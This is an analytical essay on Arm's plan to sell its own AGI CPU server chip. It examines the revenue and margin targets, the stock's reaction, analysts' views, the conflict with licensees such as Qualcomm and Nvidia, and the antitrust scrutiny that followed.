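Arm set separate margin targets for the two businesses. Operating margin deducts the cost of research, sales and administration, which gross margin does not. In the table, each business's revenue and margins come from Child. The split of earnings comes from Ian Thornton, an investor relations executive at Arm, who answered questions in Tokyo on 30 March, as transcribed in SoftBank Group's *Arm Business Briefing Q&A* (2026). The other figures follow from Arm's minimum margins.

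| FYE31 | IP and subsystems | AGI CPU | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Gross margin | 99% | at least 50% | about 70% |
| Operating margin | over 65% | over 30% | about 44% |
| Operating profit | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11 billion |
| Earnings per share | about $6 | about $3 | over $9 |

The chip would therefore supply 60% of revenue but only about a third of earnings. Its share of operating profit is higher, at 41%, so Thornton may have rounded the numbers or counted Arm's interest income with the IP business. Total earnings of $9 a share are consistent with the margins. Arm has about 1.07 billion shares, so an operating profit of $11 billion is a little over $10 a share. Earnings of $9 would leave about an eighth of that for tax.

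These profit figures exclude some costs, chiefly the shares Arm awards to its employees. Thornton put Arm's operating margin at around 40% without those costs, but operating income in Arm's FYE26 accounts, which include them, was $900 million, or 18% of revenue.

The IP target is the less ambitious of the two. Child expects royalties to grow by 20% a year, from $2.6 billion to $6.5 billion. Licences would have to supply the other $3.5 billion, which would require growth of only about 9% a year, compared with more than 20% a year recently. The royalty forecast is more demanding. Child said royalties had grown by more than 20% a year over the previous two years, but they rose by only 11% in the quarter to March 2026, according to *ARM Stock Drops After CEO Flags Supply Risks* (Nayar, 2026).

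Child's main evidence for the royalty forecast was Arm's existing contracts, which already set the royalty rate for 70% of the revenue Arm expects to collect between FYE27 and FYE31, and for about 60% in the final year. The five-year share is 95% for cars and robots, 85% for data centers and 65% for phones and other consumer devices, whose makers change designs more often. The contracts fix the rate, but Arm's income also depends on how many chips its customers sell and at what price. Briefing.com's *Arm Holdings strategic pivot to in-house silicon triggers massive re-rating* (2026) therefore overstated the certainty of this revenue by describing it as "already secured".

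Arm's adjusted operating expenses, which exclude the direct cost of sales, were about $2.9 billion in FYE26. Child expects them to grow by a mid-teens percentage each year. At 15% a year, they would reach $5.8 billion in FYE31, and operating profit would be about $11.6 billion, slightly above the minimum in the table.

Growth of 15% a year in adjusted spending would be a marked slowdown. Arm's annual report shows that total operating costs rose by 33% in FYE26, from $3,076 million to $4,098 million, before the company had any revenue from the chip. If adjusted spending grew by 25% a year instead, Arm could meet both revenue targets and still earn only about $7 a share.

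### The $1,000 chip

Child used an imaginary $1,000 chip to explain why Arm would accept a lower margin. Arm's royalty on it would be about $50 for IP or $100 for a subsystem, virtually all of it gross profit. If Arm sold the chip itself, it would spend about $500 on having it made and keep the other $500 as gross profit. The bank HSBC had made a similar comparison before the launch, estimating about $1,000 in revenue per chip, against $36 to $132 in royalties, according to the trading site MEXC.

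By Child's figures, selling one Arm chip makes up for the royalties Arm loses when a subsystem licensee sells five fewer chips, or when a licensee using only Arm's IP sells ten fewer. If every Arm chip replaced one licensee's chip, Arm would still gain $400 per chip. Child doesn't expect Arm's chips to displace its IP business, though he accepts that some customers may switch.

Gross profit overstates what Arm earns from the chip, however, because it leaves out the cost of developing, selling and supporting it. At the 30% operating margin Arm is aiming for, $300 of the $500 remains. Arm has already designed the subsystem, so losing a royalty saves it almost nothing and reduces operating profit by the full $100. One chip sale therefore offsets three lost subsystem sales, not five. The comparison also assumes that both chips sell for the same price. If the licensee's chip sold for twice as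 much as Arm's, the lost royalty would double, and one Arm sale would offset only one and a half lost subsystem sales.

Thornton told SoftBank Group's briefing that almost all the costs of the chip business were already in Arm's accounts, so any gross profit would raise earnings from the start. That may hold for the first few years, but not for the target year. A 50% gross margin and a 30% operating margin on $15 billion of revenue imply $3 billion in running costs, more than Arm's entire adjusted running costs in FYE26.

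Child's example also leaves out the risk of unsold stock. At a 50% gross margin, each unsold chip would wipe out the gross profit on one that sold. On $15 billion in sales, Arm would spend $7.5 billion a year making chips, about 62 times its total cost of sales in FYE26. Three months' stock would tie up almost $1.9 billion, while Thornton said Arm was generating about $1 billion of free cash a year.

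### From $2.4 billion to more than $100 billion

Child argued that selling chips opens a far larger market than licensing does. The table shows the steps in his argument. Its third figure comes from Arm's slides for the same event.

| What Arm could sell | Maximum revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Subsystems, at a 10% royalty, to hyperscalers that design their own CPUs | $2.4 billion |
| Complete chips to the same hyperscalers | $24 billion |
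| Complete chips to all data center operators | about $50 billion |
| The same in FYE31, after five years of growth | over $100 billion |

All four figures assume that Arm wins every sale. The tenfold increase at the start comes entirely from counting the price of the chip instead of the royalty. Gross profit increases only fivefold, from $2.4 billion to $12 billion.

Arm expects to capture little of that $24 billion. Thornton said the $15 billion target assumes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy no chips from Arm and keep designing their own. Most of the target therefore has to come from the new customers in the third row and the growth in the fourth, with Meta as the main exception among the hyperscalers.

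That makes the $15 billion target harder to reach than a 15% share of a $100 billion market would suggest. If hyperscalers' own designs keep their present share of about 48%, only about $52 billion of that market would be open to Arm in FYE31, and Arm would need to win 29% of it in competition with Intel, AMD and Nvidia. If AMD's August forecast of a $220 billion market is right, Arm would need 13% of the part open to it.

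Child also mentioned a market of more than $1.5 trillion, a figure that several reports repeated. Accelerators make up over $1 trillion of it, and the AGI CPU can't compete for any of that. When asked about accelerators at an event in Tokyo, Thornton said the market was attractive but that Arm had nothing to announce. The $9 earnings target doesn't include accelerators.

The day after the launch, Bajarin (2026), in *Arm's Move Into Merchant Silicon Is About Escaping the Revenue Ceiling*, used Child's steps to argue that Arm had to sell chips because licensing alone would probably hit a revenue ceiling, though he expected licensing to keep growing for years. A royalty does limit Arm to a fraction of each chip's price, but the $2.4 billion figure describes a single year's market, so it isn't a fixed ceiling. It rises as hyperscalers build more CPUs and more expensive ones. HSBC expected royalties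 from server CPUs to reach as much as $4 billion by FYE31.

Bajarin's other, stronger argument is that subsystems suit only companies with enough engineers to finish a chip, while a finished processor can reach telecoms companies, smaller cloud providers and ordinary businesses too. A customer can also license a design for one purpose, buy Arm's chip for another, and run the same software on both.

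### Whether the sales can grow fast enough

At the launch, Arm could see more than $1 billion of demand for the chip over two years, and Child said the vast majority would fall in FYE28. He described an "exponential ramp" from there to $15 billion. When an analyst asked how Arm would get there, Child said he expected sales to roughly double the following year, double again, and perhaps slightly more than double the year after that, according to Arm's transcript.

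Those doublings lead to $8 billion or $9 billion, not $15 billion.

| | FYE28 | FYE29 | FYE30 | FYE31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's doublings | $1 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8–9 billion |
| Steady growth to the target | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.1 billion | $15 billion |
| Doublings from a higher start | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |

To reach the target from $1 billion, sales would have to grow nearly 2.5-fold each year. If they only doubled in each of the first two years, they would have to rise 3.75-fold in the third. Child was answering off the cuff and said "roughly", so imprecision may explain part of the $6 billion difference, but probably not all of it.

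Three doublings would be enough to reach the target if revenue started at $2 billion. Nayar reported that in May Arm raised its estimate of demand for FYE27 and FYE28 to $2 billion, but this was demand rather than sales, and part of it fell in FYE27.

Child said revenue would grow this fast because Arm would win more customers, the shortage of memory chips that was holding back new servers would ease, and later processors would cost more. Thornton said the third AGI CPU should be entering large-scale production by FYE31, with the first two still selling. The last and steepest part of the increase therefore depends on a chip that Arm was still defining in March 2026.

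Haas told investors that they could trust the forecast because Arm had beaten the one it made when it listed in 2023. Child gave licence revenue as an example. Arm had then expected it to grow by a low single-digit percentage, but it has recently grown by more than 20% a year. This shows that Arm's management has been cautious when forecasting a licensing business that it had run for more than 30 years, but it had no such experience with chips. Thornton conceded that "going from nothing to something is always hard to forecast".

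### How many chips that means

Arm keeps its exact prices secret, but it indicated to investors that a chip costs roughly $2,000. At that price, $1 billion in revenue would require selling 500,000 chips, and $15 billion would require 7.5 million.

Later chips will probably cost more. In the transcript, an Arm executive says most people expect prices in the next generations to rise "by $50, maybe $75, maybe even double", depending on the number of cores. He almost certainly meant 50% and 75%, because $50 would be a trivial increase on a $2,000 chip. Arm would need to sell 5 million chips in FYE31 at an average price of $3,000, or 3.75 million at $4,000.

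An investor in Tokyo used Haas's forecast of 120 million cores per gigawatt to estimate how many chips each gigawatt would need. Assuming 200 cores per chip, he got roughly half a million (the exact result is 600,000), and he asked whether Arm's target was based on a similar calculation. Thornton wouldn't give a number of chips, but said Arm could reach $15 billion through a few large customers or many smaller ones.

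At $2,000 for 136 cores, a core costs about $14.70, so 120 million cores per gigawatt would bring Arm almost $1.8 billion per gigawatt. To sell $15 billion worth in FYE31, Arm would have to supply every CPU in about 8.5 gigawatts of new AI data centers that year. Meta's Prometheus cluster is about one gigawatt. If operators needed only the original 30 million cores per gigawatt, Arm would have to supply 34 gigawatts of data centers.

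Arm will surely have to share these data centers with other CPU makers, which raises both figures. They fall if Arm can charge more per core, or if it sells many chips for ordinary servers, as Meta's plans suggest it might. But the comparison shows how much the sales target depends on Haas's argument about agents, the least certain part of Arm's case.

### The stock on 24 and 25 March

Arm's shares closed 1.5% lower on the day of the launch, according to CNBC's *Arm jumps 13% in premarket* (2026). They rose 6% in after-hours trading after Haas gave the revenue forecast, according to ovr.news' *Arm Stock Rises on $15B Revenue Forecast for New Chip* (2026), and were up about 13% in premarket trading the next morning.

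Arm's shares rose further in early trading, reaching $162.10, a gain of 20% and their highest level since November, Ajmera and Babu reported for Reuters. They closed at $157, 16% above the previous day's price of about $135, according to *Arm Holdings Stock Jumps 16% On New In-House Chip For AI* (Raghunath, 2026). It was Arm's largest one-day rise since 9 April 2025 and added roughly $24 billion to the company's value. SoftBank's shares rose 7.9% in Tokyo, according to CMC Markets' *ARM Stock* (2026).

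The revenue forecast probably lifted Arm's stock more than the chip did, because the shares ended the day lower even after Haas had presented the processor and its customers in the morning keynote. Analysts at Citi thought the chip, its customers and the forecast had all contributed to the rise. They called Arm's plan to make a chip a poorly kept secret, but said investors hadn't expected a fully developed processor, the backing of companies like Meta and OpenAI, or such a high revenue target.

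Some reports overstated the chip's revenue target. The headline item in torre.news' *Arm jumps 16% as company expects revenue windfall from new chip* (2026) reported that the chip alone would bring in six times the $4 billion that Arm made in 2025. It is the $25 billion target for the whole company that is about six times that amount; the chip's $15 billion target is less than four times as much.

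Investors also took the forecast as good news for CPUs in general. Intel and AMD each rose more than 5% that morning, although Arm had just announced it would compete with them directly. Both stocks should have fallen if investors had thought Arm would mainly take sales from x86 chips.

Arm's stock may have risen so much partly because few of its shares trade freely. SoftBank owns most of the company, and the research firm AlphaValue put the freely traded portion at about 10%. Horner (2026), in *Arm Stock Gaps Higher After Unveiling First In-House Chip*, reported that investors betting on a fall had sold short 10.7% of the available shares. Short sellers eventually have to buy shares back, and a sudden rise can force them to do it quickly, which pushes the price up further. How much of this happened on 25 March is unknown.

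By late March the shares had fallen back to a closing price near $137, according to TIKR, only slightly above their price before the launch. They then climbed to a high of $237.68 by 24 April.

### What analysts thought the shares were worth

Most analysts who changed their view in March became more optimistic. The table combines ratings and price targets from Shekhawat's *Why Did Arm Stock Close 16% Higher Today?* (2026), MEXC and Barchart's *Morgan Stanley Just Downgraded Arm Stock on Chipmaking Pivot*. HSBC upgraded the stock four days before the launch, when the chip was still a rumour.

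| Firm | When | Rating | Price target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 20 March | Reduce to Buy | $90 to $205 |
| Barclays | 25 March | Overweight, unchanged | $165 to $200 |
| RBC Capital | 25 March | Outperform, unchanged | $130 to $175 |
| Raymond James | 25 March | Market Perform to Outperform | $166 |
| Morgan Stanley | 7 April | Overweight to Equal-Weight | $150 |

Citi argued for a higher valuation, calculating that $15 billion in chip sales would add $7.5 billion of gross profit and $5 billion of operating profit. It concluded that investors should not worry about the lower margin. The reasoning is sound if Arm reaches the $15 billion. Seaport Research Partners called the move "risky, but a highly compelling opportunity".

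HSBC's case relied more on royalties. At a 10% royalty, its $4 billion estimate for server CPUs implies that licensees would sell $40 billion worth of them, and a lower rate would imply more. Adding $15 billion of Arm's own chips would bring Arm-based processors to more than half of the $100 billion market Arm forecasts. HSBC expected server CPUs to overtake smartphones as Arm's largest source of revenue in FYE29. Child expected data centers to pass phones and other consumer devices a year later, but he was comparing broader product groups.

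Even analysts who liked the plan saw problems with it. RBC warned of lower gross margins and conflict with Arm's licensees, and Morningstar's *ARM Holdings PLC ADR* lists the same conflict as the main argument against the stock. Bank of America had said before the launch that the chip's sales might take three to four years to build up, according to *Arm Holdings Price Target Raised to $205*. The bank also pointed out that smartphone royalties were falling.

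Lee Simpson of Morgan Stanley downgraded the shares on 7 April. He considered the chip "strategically sound" but thought investors were expecting results too soon. In his view, Arm would have to spend more on engineers well before the chip earned much, and the memory shortage could reduce royalties by limiting how many phones and computers Arm's customers could build. He also thought the dispute with Qualcomm might make it harder to raise royalty rates.

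Invezz's *Arm stock falls as Morgan Stanley gives reality check on chip plans* (2026) reports that Simpson forecast earnings of $1.60 a share for FYE26, $2.05 for the next year and $4.16 by 2028, as the chip business grows. The last figure is surprisingly high for a sceptic. Sales of $1 billion would add only about 40 cents a share after tax, so Simpson must have expected either much higher chip sales than Arm did or a very large increase in royalties and licences.

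The shares were already expensive. At $162.10, they cost about 63 times analysts' expected earnings for the next 12 months, compared with 27 times for AMD and 71 for Intel, according to Ajmera and Babu. Barchart calculated a multiple of almost 82 in April, even though the price was lower, because it used a lower earnings estimate. AMD is a more useful comparison than Intel, whose multiple was high mainly because its profits were so small. Investors were paying more than twice as much for each dollar of Arm's expected earnings as for each dollar of AMD's.

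Arm's targets can justify such a price, but they leave little room for a shortfall. Suppose Arm earns $9 a share in FYE31 and investors then pay 25 times earnings, close to what they paid for AMD in March 2026. The shares would be worth $225, and a buyer at $157 would have earned about 7.5% a year over five years. If the IP business met its target but the chip earned nothing, Arm would earn $6 a share, and at the same multiple the shares would be worth $150, less than the buyer paid.

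## Since March 2026: competing with companies that license Arm's designs

When Arm only licensed designs, it earned money on every Arm-based chip, whoever sold it. In December 2024, Reuters called the company "a neutral player" in the chip industry. Arm is no longer neutral in data centers, where buyers can now choose between the AGI CPU and a licensee's processor. Arm would rather make the sale itself, because by Child's figures its gross profit is at least five times the royalty it would otherwise collect.

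Arm's new competitors also depend on it. Arm sets their licence fees and royalties and decides when to release new designs. Licensees report their chip sales to Arm every quarter, and where the royalty is a percentage of the selling price, those reports reveal prices too. Arm also talks to the licensees' customers. In Arm's investor session in March, Haas said the company discussed its plans with many businesses that didn't buy from it directly, and that the Meta deal came partly out of such conversations. These talks help Arm design processors that suit the software, but Arm can also learn from them which buyers are unhappy with what its licensees offer.

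At the rates Child gave, a licensee that sells a $2,000 processor owes Arm $100 to $200. Arm pays no royalty on its own chip, so it could charge that much less and still earn as much as a licensee with the same costs. It has little reason to undercut a licensee that would otherwise win the order, because it would lose that licensee's royalty. It has a stronger reason to cut its price when the customer would otherwise buy an x86 chip, on which Arm earns no royalty. A licensee bidding for the same order would then have to match Arm's lower price.

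### Which licensees have the most to lose

Five large licensees have their own server CPUs or are planning them. The table is based mostly on Haas's summary in Arm's July earnings call and Patrizio's September article.

| Company and chip | Figures and status in 2026 | Who gets the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 cores; Amazon plans to deploy tens of millions of cores for agents | Amazon's own cloud |
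| Google Axion | Runs agents' containers and serves as head node for Google's latest accelerators | Google's own cloud |
| Microsoft Cobalt 200 | 132 cores; Microsoft expanded its Cobalt 200 cloud service by July | Microsoft's own cloud |
| Nvidia Vera | In production by July; up to 50% faster than comparable x86 systems and twice as energy-efficient, according to Haas | Buyers of Nvidia's AI systems, and companies that want only the CPU |
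| Qualcomm Dragonfly C1000 | Qualcomm had announced plans to enter the market by July | Other companies' data centers |

Arm can't take chip sales from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they rent out computing time on their processors and don't sell the chips. Their own efficient CPUs let them offer cheaper computing than smaller clouds that buy from Intel or AMD. The AGI CPU could reduce that advantage by giving the smaller clouds a similar processor without the cost of designing one. Patrizio lists Oracle and the cloud company Verda among the chip's supporters. Microsoft may lose the most of its advantage, because its Cobalt 200 has almost as many cores as the AGI CPU, and they are the same type.

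Nvidia and Qualcomm want to sell to the same buyers as Arm. Nvidia has some protection because many customers will buy Vera as part of a system that connects it to Nvidia's accelerators over NVLink, which the AGI CPU doesn't support. Qualcomm is the most exposed of the five because it has no such base in AI data centers, is entering the market at about the same time as Arm, and had been negotiating with Meta, which became Arm's lead customer.

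Nvidia and Qualcomm, the licensees that compete most directly with Arm, design their own cores, however, so Arm couldn't hold them back by delivering a Neoverse design late. They need only the instruction set and the material for testing that a core follows it. The three cloud companies use Neoverse designs, so a late or inferior one would hurt them much more.

Some smaller licensees may also become competitors. At Arm's launch-day media session, a journalist asked about MediaTek and Novatek, two Taiwanese chip companies that work with Neoverse. Awad said he saw no overlap "right now", because many such partners were making chiplets, processors coupled to accelerators, or smaller chips for networking. But the same day, Sur of J.P. Morgan counted MediaTek among the companies bringing server CPUs to the open market.

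### Whether the market has room for everyone

When asked about the conflict, Haas usually says that the market is "massive" and underserved. Two analysts challenged this in the investor session. Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked how Arm could be so sure that its chip wouldn't take sales from Nvidia's. Sur named seven companies that already had Arm-based data center chips or were preparing them: Qualcomm, Nvidia, MediaTek, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. He argued that they could supply all 120 million cores per gigawatt that Haas had forecast.

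The companies on Sur's list are less of a threat to Arm than they seem. Four of the seven make chips for their own use, so Meta can't buy an Axion or a Graviton for its data centers. That left three possible sellers, and one of them, Nvidia, had not yet brought Vera into production in March. But Sur's objection will be stronger in 2027 and 2028, when the AGI CPU will reach most of its buyers, because Vera will be widely available by then and Qualcomm may be selling its chip too.

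Haas replied to Sur that Arm could take business from x86, sell to companies that still ran old software, and supply head nodes and network equipment. Awad added that the AGI CPU was "the only offering" for companies that used Neoverse chips in the cloud and wanted the same in their own buildings. That was an exaggeration, because server makers were already selling businesses Nvidia's older Grace processor, which also has Neoverse cores.

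Awad gave Seymore a different answer, saying that companies design a processor to gain an advantage in a particular system, usually one built around their own accelerators, while Arm's chip is for general use. This describes Google's Axion as a head node quite well, but not the Vera that Nvidia sells without accelerators, which Seymore was asking about.

The figures for the first two years support Haas's position. At $2,000 each, $1 billion of AGI CPUs is 500,000 chips with 68 million cores. Arm's licensees shipped 500 million Neoverse cores in the nine months before the July call, after taking six years to ship the first billion. Even if every AGI CPU replaced a licensee's chip, licensees would lose only about a tenth of a year's shipments at that pace. If the replaced chips cost the same and carried a 10% royalty, Arm would lose $100 million in royalties, or 4% of its FYE26 total.

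The same calculation gives a very different result for FYE31, when replacing $15 billion of licensees' chips would cost Arm up to $1.5 billion in royalties, 23% of the amount Child expects that year. Arm's own sales would still more than make up for this, but its licensees would have lost $15 billion of business to their supplier. The real losses should be much lower, because many AGI CPUs will replace x86 chips or meet new demand. Still, the market has to grow roughly as fast as Arm predicts for there to be enough demand for everyone.

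Haas said in July that wafers, memory, substrates and test equipment were all very scarce and that even CPU makers with their own factories couldn't meet demand. In such a market, licensees can sell every chip they make, so Arm doesn't take customers from them. But Arm and its licensees buy from many of the same suppliers. Wafers used for the AGI CPU aren't available to licensees, so Arm could still reduce their sales.

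### Free choice and shared software

Haas also said in the media session that Arm might ask every customer to buy the AGI CPU, but if a customer preferred a subsystem or a single design, "that's okay". Awad said customers benefit from being able to mix licensed designs and finished chips.

Haas compared the chip with Arm's subsystems. When Arm planned to extend them from data centers to phones and cars, people asked whether it was competing with its customers and whether they would hate it. By 2026, Arm had subsystem customers in all three markets. But a licensee decides whether to buy a subsystem and can sell a chip made with it, while the decision to buy the AGI CPU belongs to the licensee's customer. Qualcomm can refuse to buy Arm's chip and still lose an order to it, so freedom of choice doesn't help Qualcomm much. The freedom-of-choice argument works best for a company like Microsoft,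 which uses its own processors and can ignore Arm's.

Arm argues that each new Arm-based server gives programmers another reason to adapt their software for Arm, which helps all the licensees. Haas gave the example of SAP, which plans to send work that doesn't fit on its own AGI CPU system to Amazon's cloud. He said this could create business for Amazon "that may not have existed before".

SAP is an odd example because its database already ran on Arm processors in Amazon's cloud before Arm sold its own chips. SAP could just as easily use the AGI CPU to move work out of Amazon's cloud and into its own data centers. The general argument is more convincing for software that has not run on Arm processors before. If a bank adapts a program for the AGI CPU, it can later run that program on Graviton, Axion or Cobalt with little extra work, so all three cloud companies gain a possible customer.

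Shared software also makes it easier for licensees that sell chips to lose customers. A company that has adapted its software to Nvidia's Vera can switch to an AGI CPU far more easily than to an x86 chip. Nvidia and Qualcomm benefit when more software runs on Arm, but Arm's chip is also the closest substitute for theirs.

### Equal access to new designs

Stephen Nellis of Reuters asked in the media session whether Arm's own chip designers would get new designs before its customers. Haas replied that Arm's contracts set detailed delivery dates, from early test versions to production-ready ones, and that Arm couldn't deviate from them. "Nobody is going to get anything any earlier internally," he said.

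The first generation supports Haas's assurance. In July 2026, Microsoft was already expanding its cloud service based on Cobalt 200, which has Neoverse V3 cores. Arm doesn't expect to start commercial deliveries of its own V3 chip until early 2027. If Arm favoured its own team, it wasn't enough to get Arm to market first. But V3 is a weak test, because Arm started the AGI CPU late, in response to Meta. V4 will be a better test, because Arm was already planning its own chips while it was developing V4. If licensees can produce V4 chips about as early as Arm does, Haas's assurance will be much more credible.

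Nellis also asked whether Arm would tell customers when its chip team discovered something useful while turning a design into silicon. Haas answered only the question about timing. Even if licensees receive the same files on the same day, Arm's engineers have an advantage because they can ask the people who designed a core why it behaves as it does, and can probably influence the next one. But licensees would benefit if Arm shared what it learned, since its team may find faults that they would otherwise have to find themselves.

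Haas's promise also doesn't cover price. Arm could deliver every design on time and still charge more for the next licence. A higher royalty would hurt a competing licensee at least as much as a short delay.

### Qualcomm's $2 verdict

On 13 October 2026, a federal jury in Delaware found that Arm had breached its licence agreement with Qualcomm and interfered in Qualcomm's relationship with Meta, according to Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*. Seven months earlier, Haas had said that Arm had to keep to its contracts.

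The agreement is Qualcomm's architecture licence. Any core that Qualcomm designs under it must carry out every instruction exactly as Arm specifies, or software written for Arm may fail. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* reports that Qualcomm accused Arm of withholding software patches and the tools for checking that cores meet the specification, and of refusing to offer reasonable licence terms. Qualcomm also alleged that Arm's conduct complicated its negotiations with customers, including Meta, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, But Jury Awards Just $2* (2026).

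Both companies declared victory after the jury rejected four of Qualcomm's six claims and awarded $1 for each of the other two. According to PC Gamer's *Qualcomm wins $2 legal decision against fellow tech giant Arm*, one dollar was for the support Arm had withheld and the other for the interference with Meta. Arm had argued that Qualcomm hadn't proved any significant financial harm, and the jury seems to have agreed.

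The finding about Meta probably concerns Qualcomm's talks about supplying Meta with a server CPU, business that Arm at least partly won with the AGI CPU. The finding undermines Arm's account of the chip's origins, in which a customer simply asked for a product that nobody else could supply. But it doesn't establish that Qualcomm would otherwise have won the order, because a court awards token damages when someone has suffered a wrong but hasn't proved a loss.

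The verdict could still cost Arm five years of royalties from Qualcomm. Qualcomm says the breach may let it invoke a clause that would free it from paying them, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026), but the judge has yet to decide. Analysts estimated in 2024 that Qualcomm paid Arm about $300 million a year, Hals and Nellis reported for Reuters, so five years would come to about $1.5 billion. To replace $300 million a year at the 50% gross margin it is aiming for, Arm would have to sell $600 million of AGI CPUs a year. Arm's shares fell only 1% after the trial, which suggests investors didn't expect the judge to go that far.

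The dispute predates the chip. In September 2025, Qualcomm (2025) said the lawsuit was already under way and accused Arm of trying to "better position Arm's own products" over those of its long-standing partners. The verdict shows Neoverse customers that a contract with Arm may not guarantee prompt support, and that a licensee may need years in court to prove a breach. It doesn't show that Arm treats them as it treated Qualcomm, because the withheld tools concern Qualcomm's own cores.

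### Complaints to regulators

Qualcomm has also complained to competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Korea's Fair Trade Commission reportedly raids Arm's Seoul office* dates the complaints to March 2025, but Bloomingbit dates the European one to 2024. Qualcomm alleges that Arm is restricting access to its technology after running an open network for more than 20 years, according to Bloomberg's *South Korea Antitrust Regulators Inspect Arm’s Office in Seoul* (2025).

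South Korea's Fair Trade Commission inspected Arm's Seoul office without warning in November 2025. The commission confirmed the visit to the legal news service MLex, according to *Arm faces South Korean antitrust probe following Qualcomm's complaint* (Lee, 2025).

The American investigation is more relevant to the AGI CPU. Bloomberg's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reported on 15 May that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining whether Arm was trying to illegally monopolise parts of the chip market. In particular, the FTC wanted to know whether Arm would refuse to license CPU designs or offer worse ones. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation.

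DIGITIMES's *Arm faces US antitrust probe* reports that the FTC notified Arm of the investigation in early 2026, after Arm had said it would develop its own processors. The investigation may therefore have started before the March launch. Arm declined to comment on the investigation but called Qualcomm's claims "baseless" and an attempt to gain leverage in a commercial dispute.

The chip makes Qualcomm's complaints more plausible. When Arm only licensed designs, it would have lost money by refusing a good customer, but now that it also sells processors, it might gain more from a weaker competitor than it loses in royalties. There is still some reason to doubt the complaints, because Qualcomm has an obvious interest in paying Arm lower royalties and made them before Arm had announced a chip.

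The FTC could order Arm to license its designs to everyone on the same terms and schedule. If Haas is right that Arm already delivers on the same schedule, that part of the order would have little effect. A limit on what Arm could charge would be much more serious, because Child's royalty forecast depends partly on higher rates. As of May, the FTC was still investigating what Arm might do, and Bloomberg reported no charges. The FTC can examine Arm's internal documents, perhaps including the 2021 message in which Haas wrote that the rest would be "hosed" if Arm built a chip.

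### What licensees have done since the launch

Licensees have mostly kept buying from Arm. In the quarter to June 2026, the first full quarter after the launch, several existing customers renewed long-term licences. Child said on the July call that some of the largest hyperscalers, as well as phone, car and robot makers, had secured access to Arm's future designs, but he didn't name them or give the terms.

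These renewals are better evidence of the licensees' attitude toward Arm than their chip sales are. A chip that ships in 2026 reflects a decision from about 2023 or 2024, but a company that renewed in the spring of 2026 knew that Arm had become a competitor. Some may have renewed reluctantly, because a cloud company with years of software and several generations of chips on Arm can't easily leave. Renewal shows that such a company needs Arm's designs, but it doesn't show that the company trusts Arm.

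Arm has also kept developing products for licensees. The Neoverse CSS N4, which it launched in September, is its most configurable subsystem so far. Customers can use it for AI systems, networking chips and other specialised processors. Arm says it delivers up to twice the performance of the N3, 1.75 times the memory bandwidth and 1.25 times the performance per watt. If the two performance figures apply at once, an N4 chip would use about 1.6 times as much power as an N3 chip.

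The N4 gives licensees features that the first AGI CPU lacks, including PCIe 7.0 and support for LPDDR6, a newer type of memory. This is a good sign for licensees, since Arm could have kept these features for its own chips. But Arm's chips follow the V series, so the N4 doesn't show how Arm will treat a licensee that wants to compete directly with the AGI CPU 2.

A licensee that wants to depend less on Arm can design its own cores. Nvidia did this with Vera, which has 88 cores of Nvidia's design, whereas Grace used Arm's. Nvidia must have made that decision years before the AGI CPU's launch, so it wasn't a response to the chip. Nvidia still needs Arm's instruction set, and Arm may need Nvidia's cooperation, so both companies have a reason to avoid a conflict. Haas said in July that Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme could let another company's Arm-based CPU connect to Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.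 Arm had nothing to announce, but this would open a large market for later AGI CPUs, and Nvidia would have a say in whether Arm could enter it.

A company that left Arm altogether would have to move to another instruction set. The main candidate is RISC-V, an open standard that anyone can use without paying a royalty. In December 2025, three months before the launch, Qualcomm bought Ventana Micro Systems, a start-up that designs RISC-V server cores. By then, Arm's plans had appeared in the press, and Arm and Qualcomm were in court against each other.

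RISC-V is unlikely to replace Arm in data centers soon because it faces the same shortage of server software that held Arm back for more than ten years. AI tools may shorten the work of porting software, as they did for Meta's engineers, but that would make it easier to leave Arm as well as to adopt it. For the next few years, Qualcomm will probably find RISC-V more useful for negotiating royalties than for replacing Arm in its main products.

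### How displacement would show up

Arm's data center royalties more than doubled in the year to the June 2026 quarter. The table shows this alongside Arm's other measures of its licensing business. The figure without SoftBank comes from subtracting the payments Arm disclosed.

| Quarter to June 2026 | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Data center royalties | More than 100% |
| All royalties | 22% |
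| Licence and other revenue | 23% |
| Licence and other revenue without SoftBank | About 12% |
| Annualised contract value | 13% |

Annualised contract value is the yearly worth of Arm's licence agreements, and it varies less from quarter to quarter than revenue does. It is growing at close to the same rate as licence revenue without SoftBank, so 12–13% is a better measure of growth in demand than the 23% that includes SoftBank. That rate is still healthy, and it exceeds the 9% or so that Arm needs to reach its FYE31 licence target.

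Arm's data center growth came largely from licensees it now competes with. Child said deployments by Google, Amazon and Nvidia were especially strong. Haas cited figures from the research firm IDC showing that spending on Arm-based servers with accelerators had nearly doubled in two quarters and overtaken spending on comparable x86 servers. Takahashi (2026) credited Nvidia with this in the headline of *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs*. Nvidia is therefore one of the main sources of Arm's royalty growth as well as Arm's strongest competitor among companies using its designs.

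It is too early to tell whether the AGI CPU will displace licensees' chips, because Arm had delivered only initial products by July. The Meta order, which Qualcomm had been trying to win, is the one likely case so far. Arm would have earned a royalty on Qualcomm's chips, so it gave up a small, fairly safe income for larger, riskier sales.

Clearer signs could appear from 2027. A licensee might cancel a server chip, or a company like Oracle might choose the AGI CPU after testing Vera. Licensees might also sign shorter contracts or start new designs on RISC-V. If the AGI CPU were displacing licensees' chips, Arm's data center royalties would grow more slowly than total sales of Arm-based server chips. A slowdown in royalties alone wouldn't be evidence of displacement, since a memory shortage or a pause in data center construction would also slow them.

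Total royalties are an even poorer guide, because phones still heavily influence them. In July, Child forecast that royalty growth would slow from 22% in the June quarter to the low teens in the September quarter, because phone sales were falling as memory became more expensive. He expected licence and other revenue, including about $200 million from SoftBank, to grow by about 30%, so he evidently didn't expect licensees to hold back.

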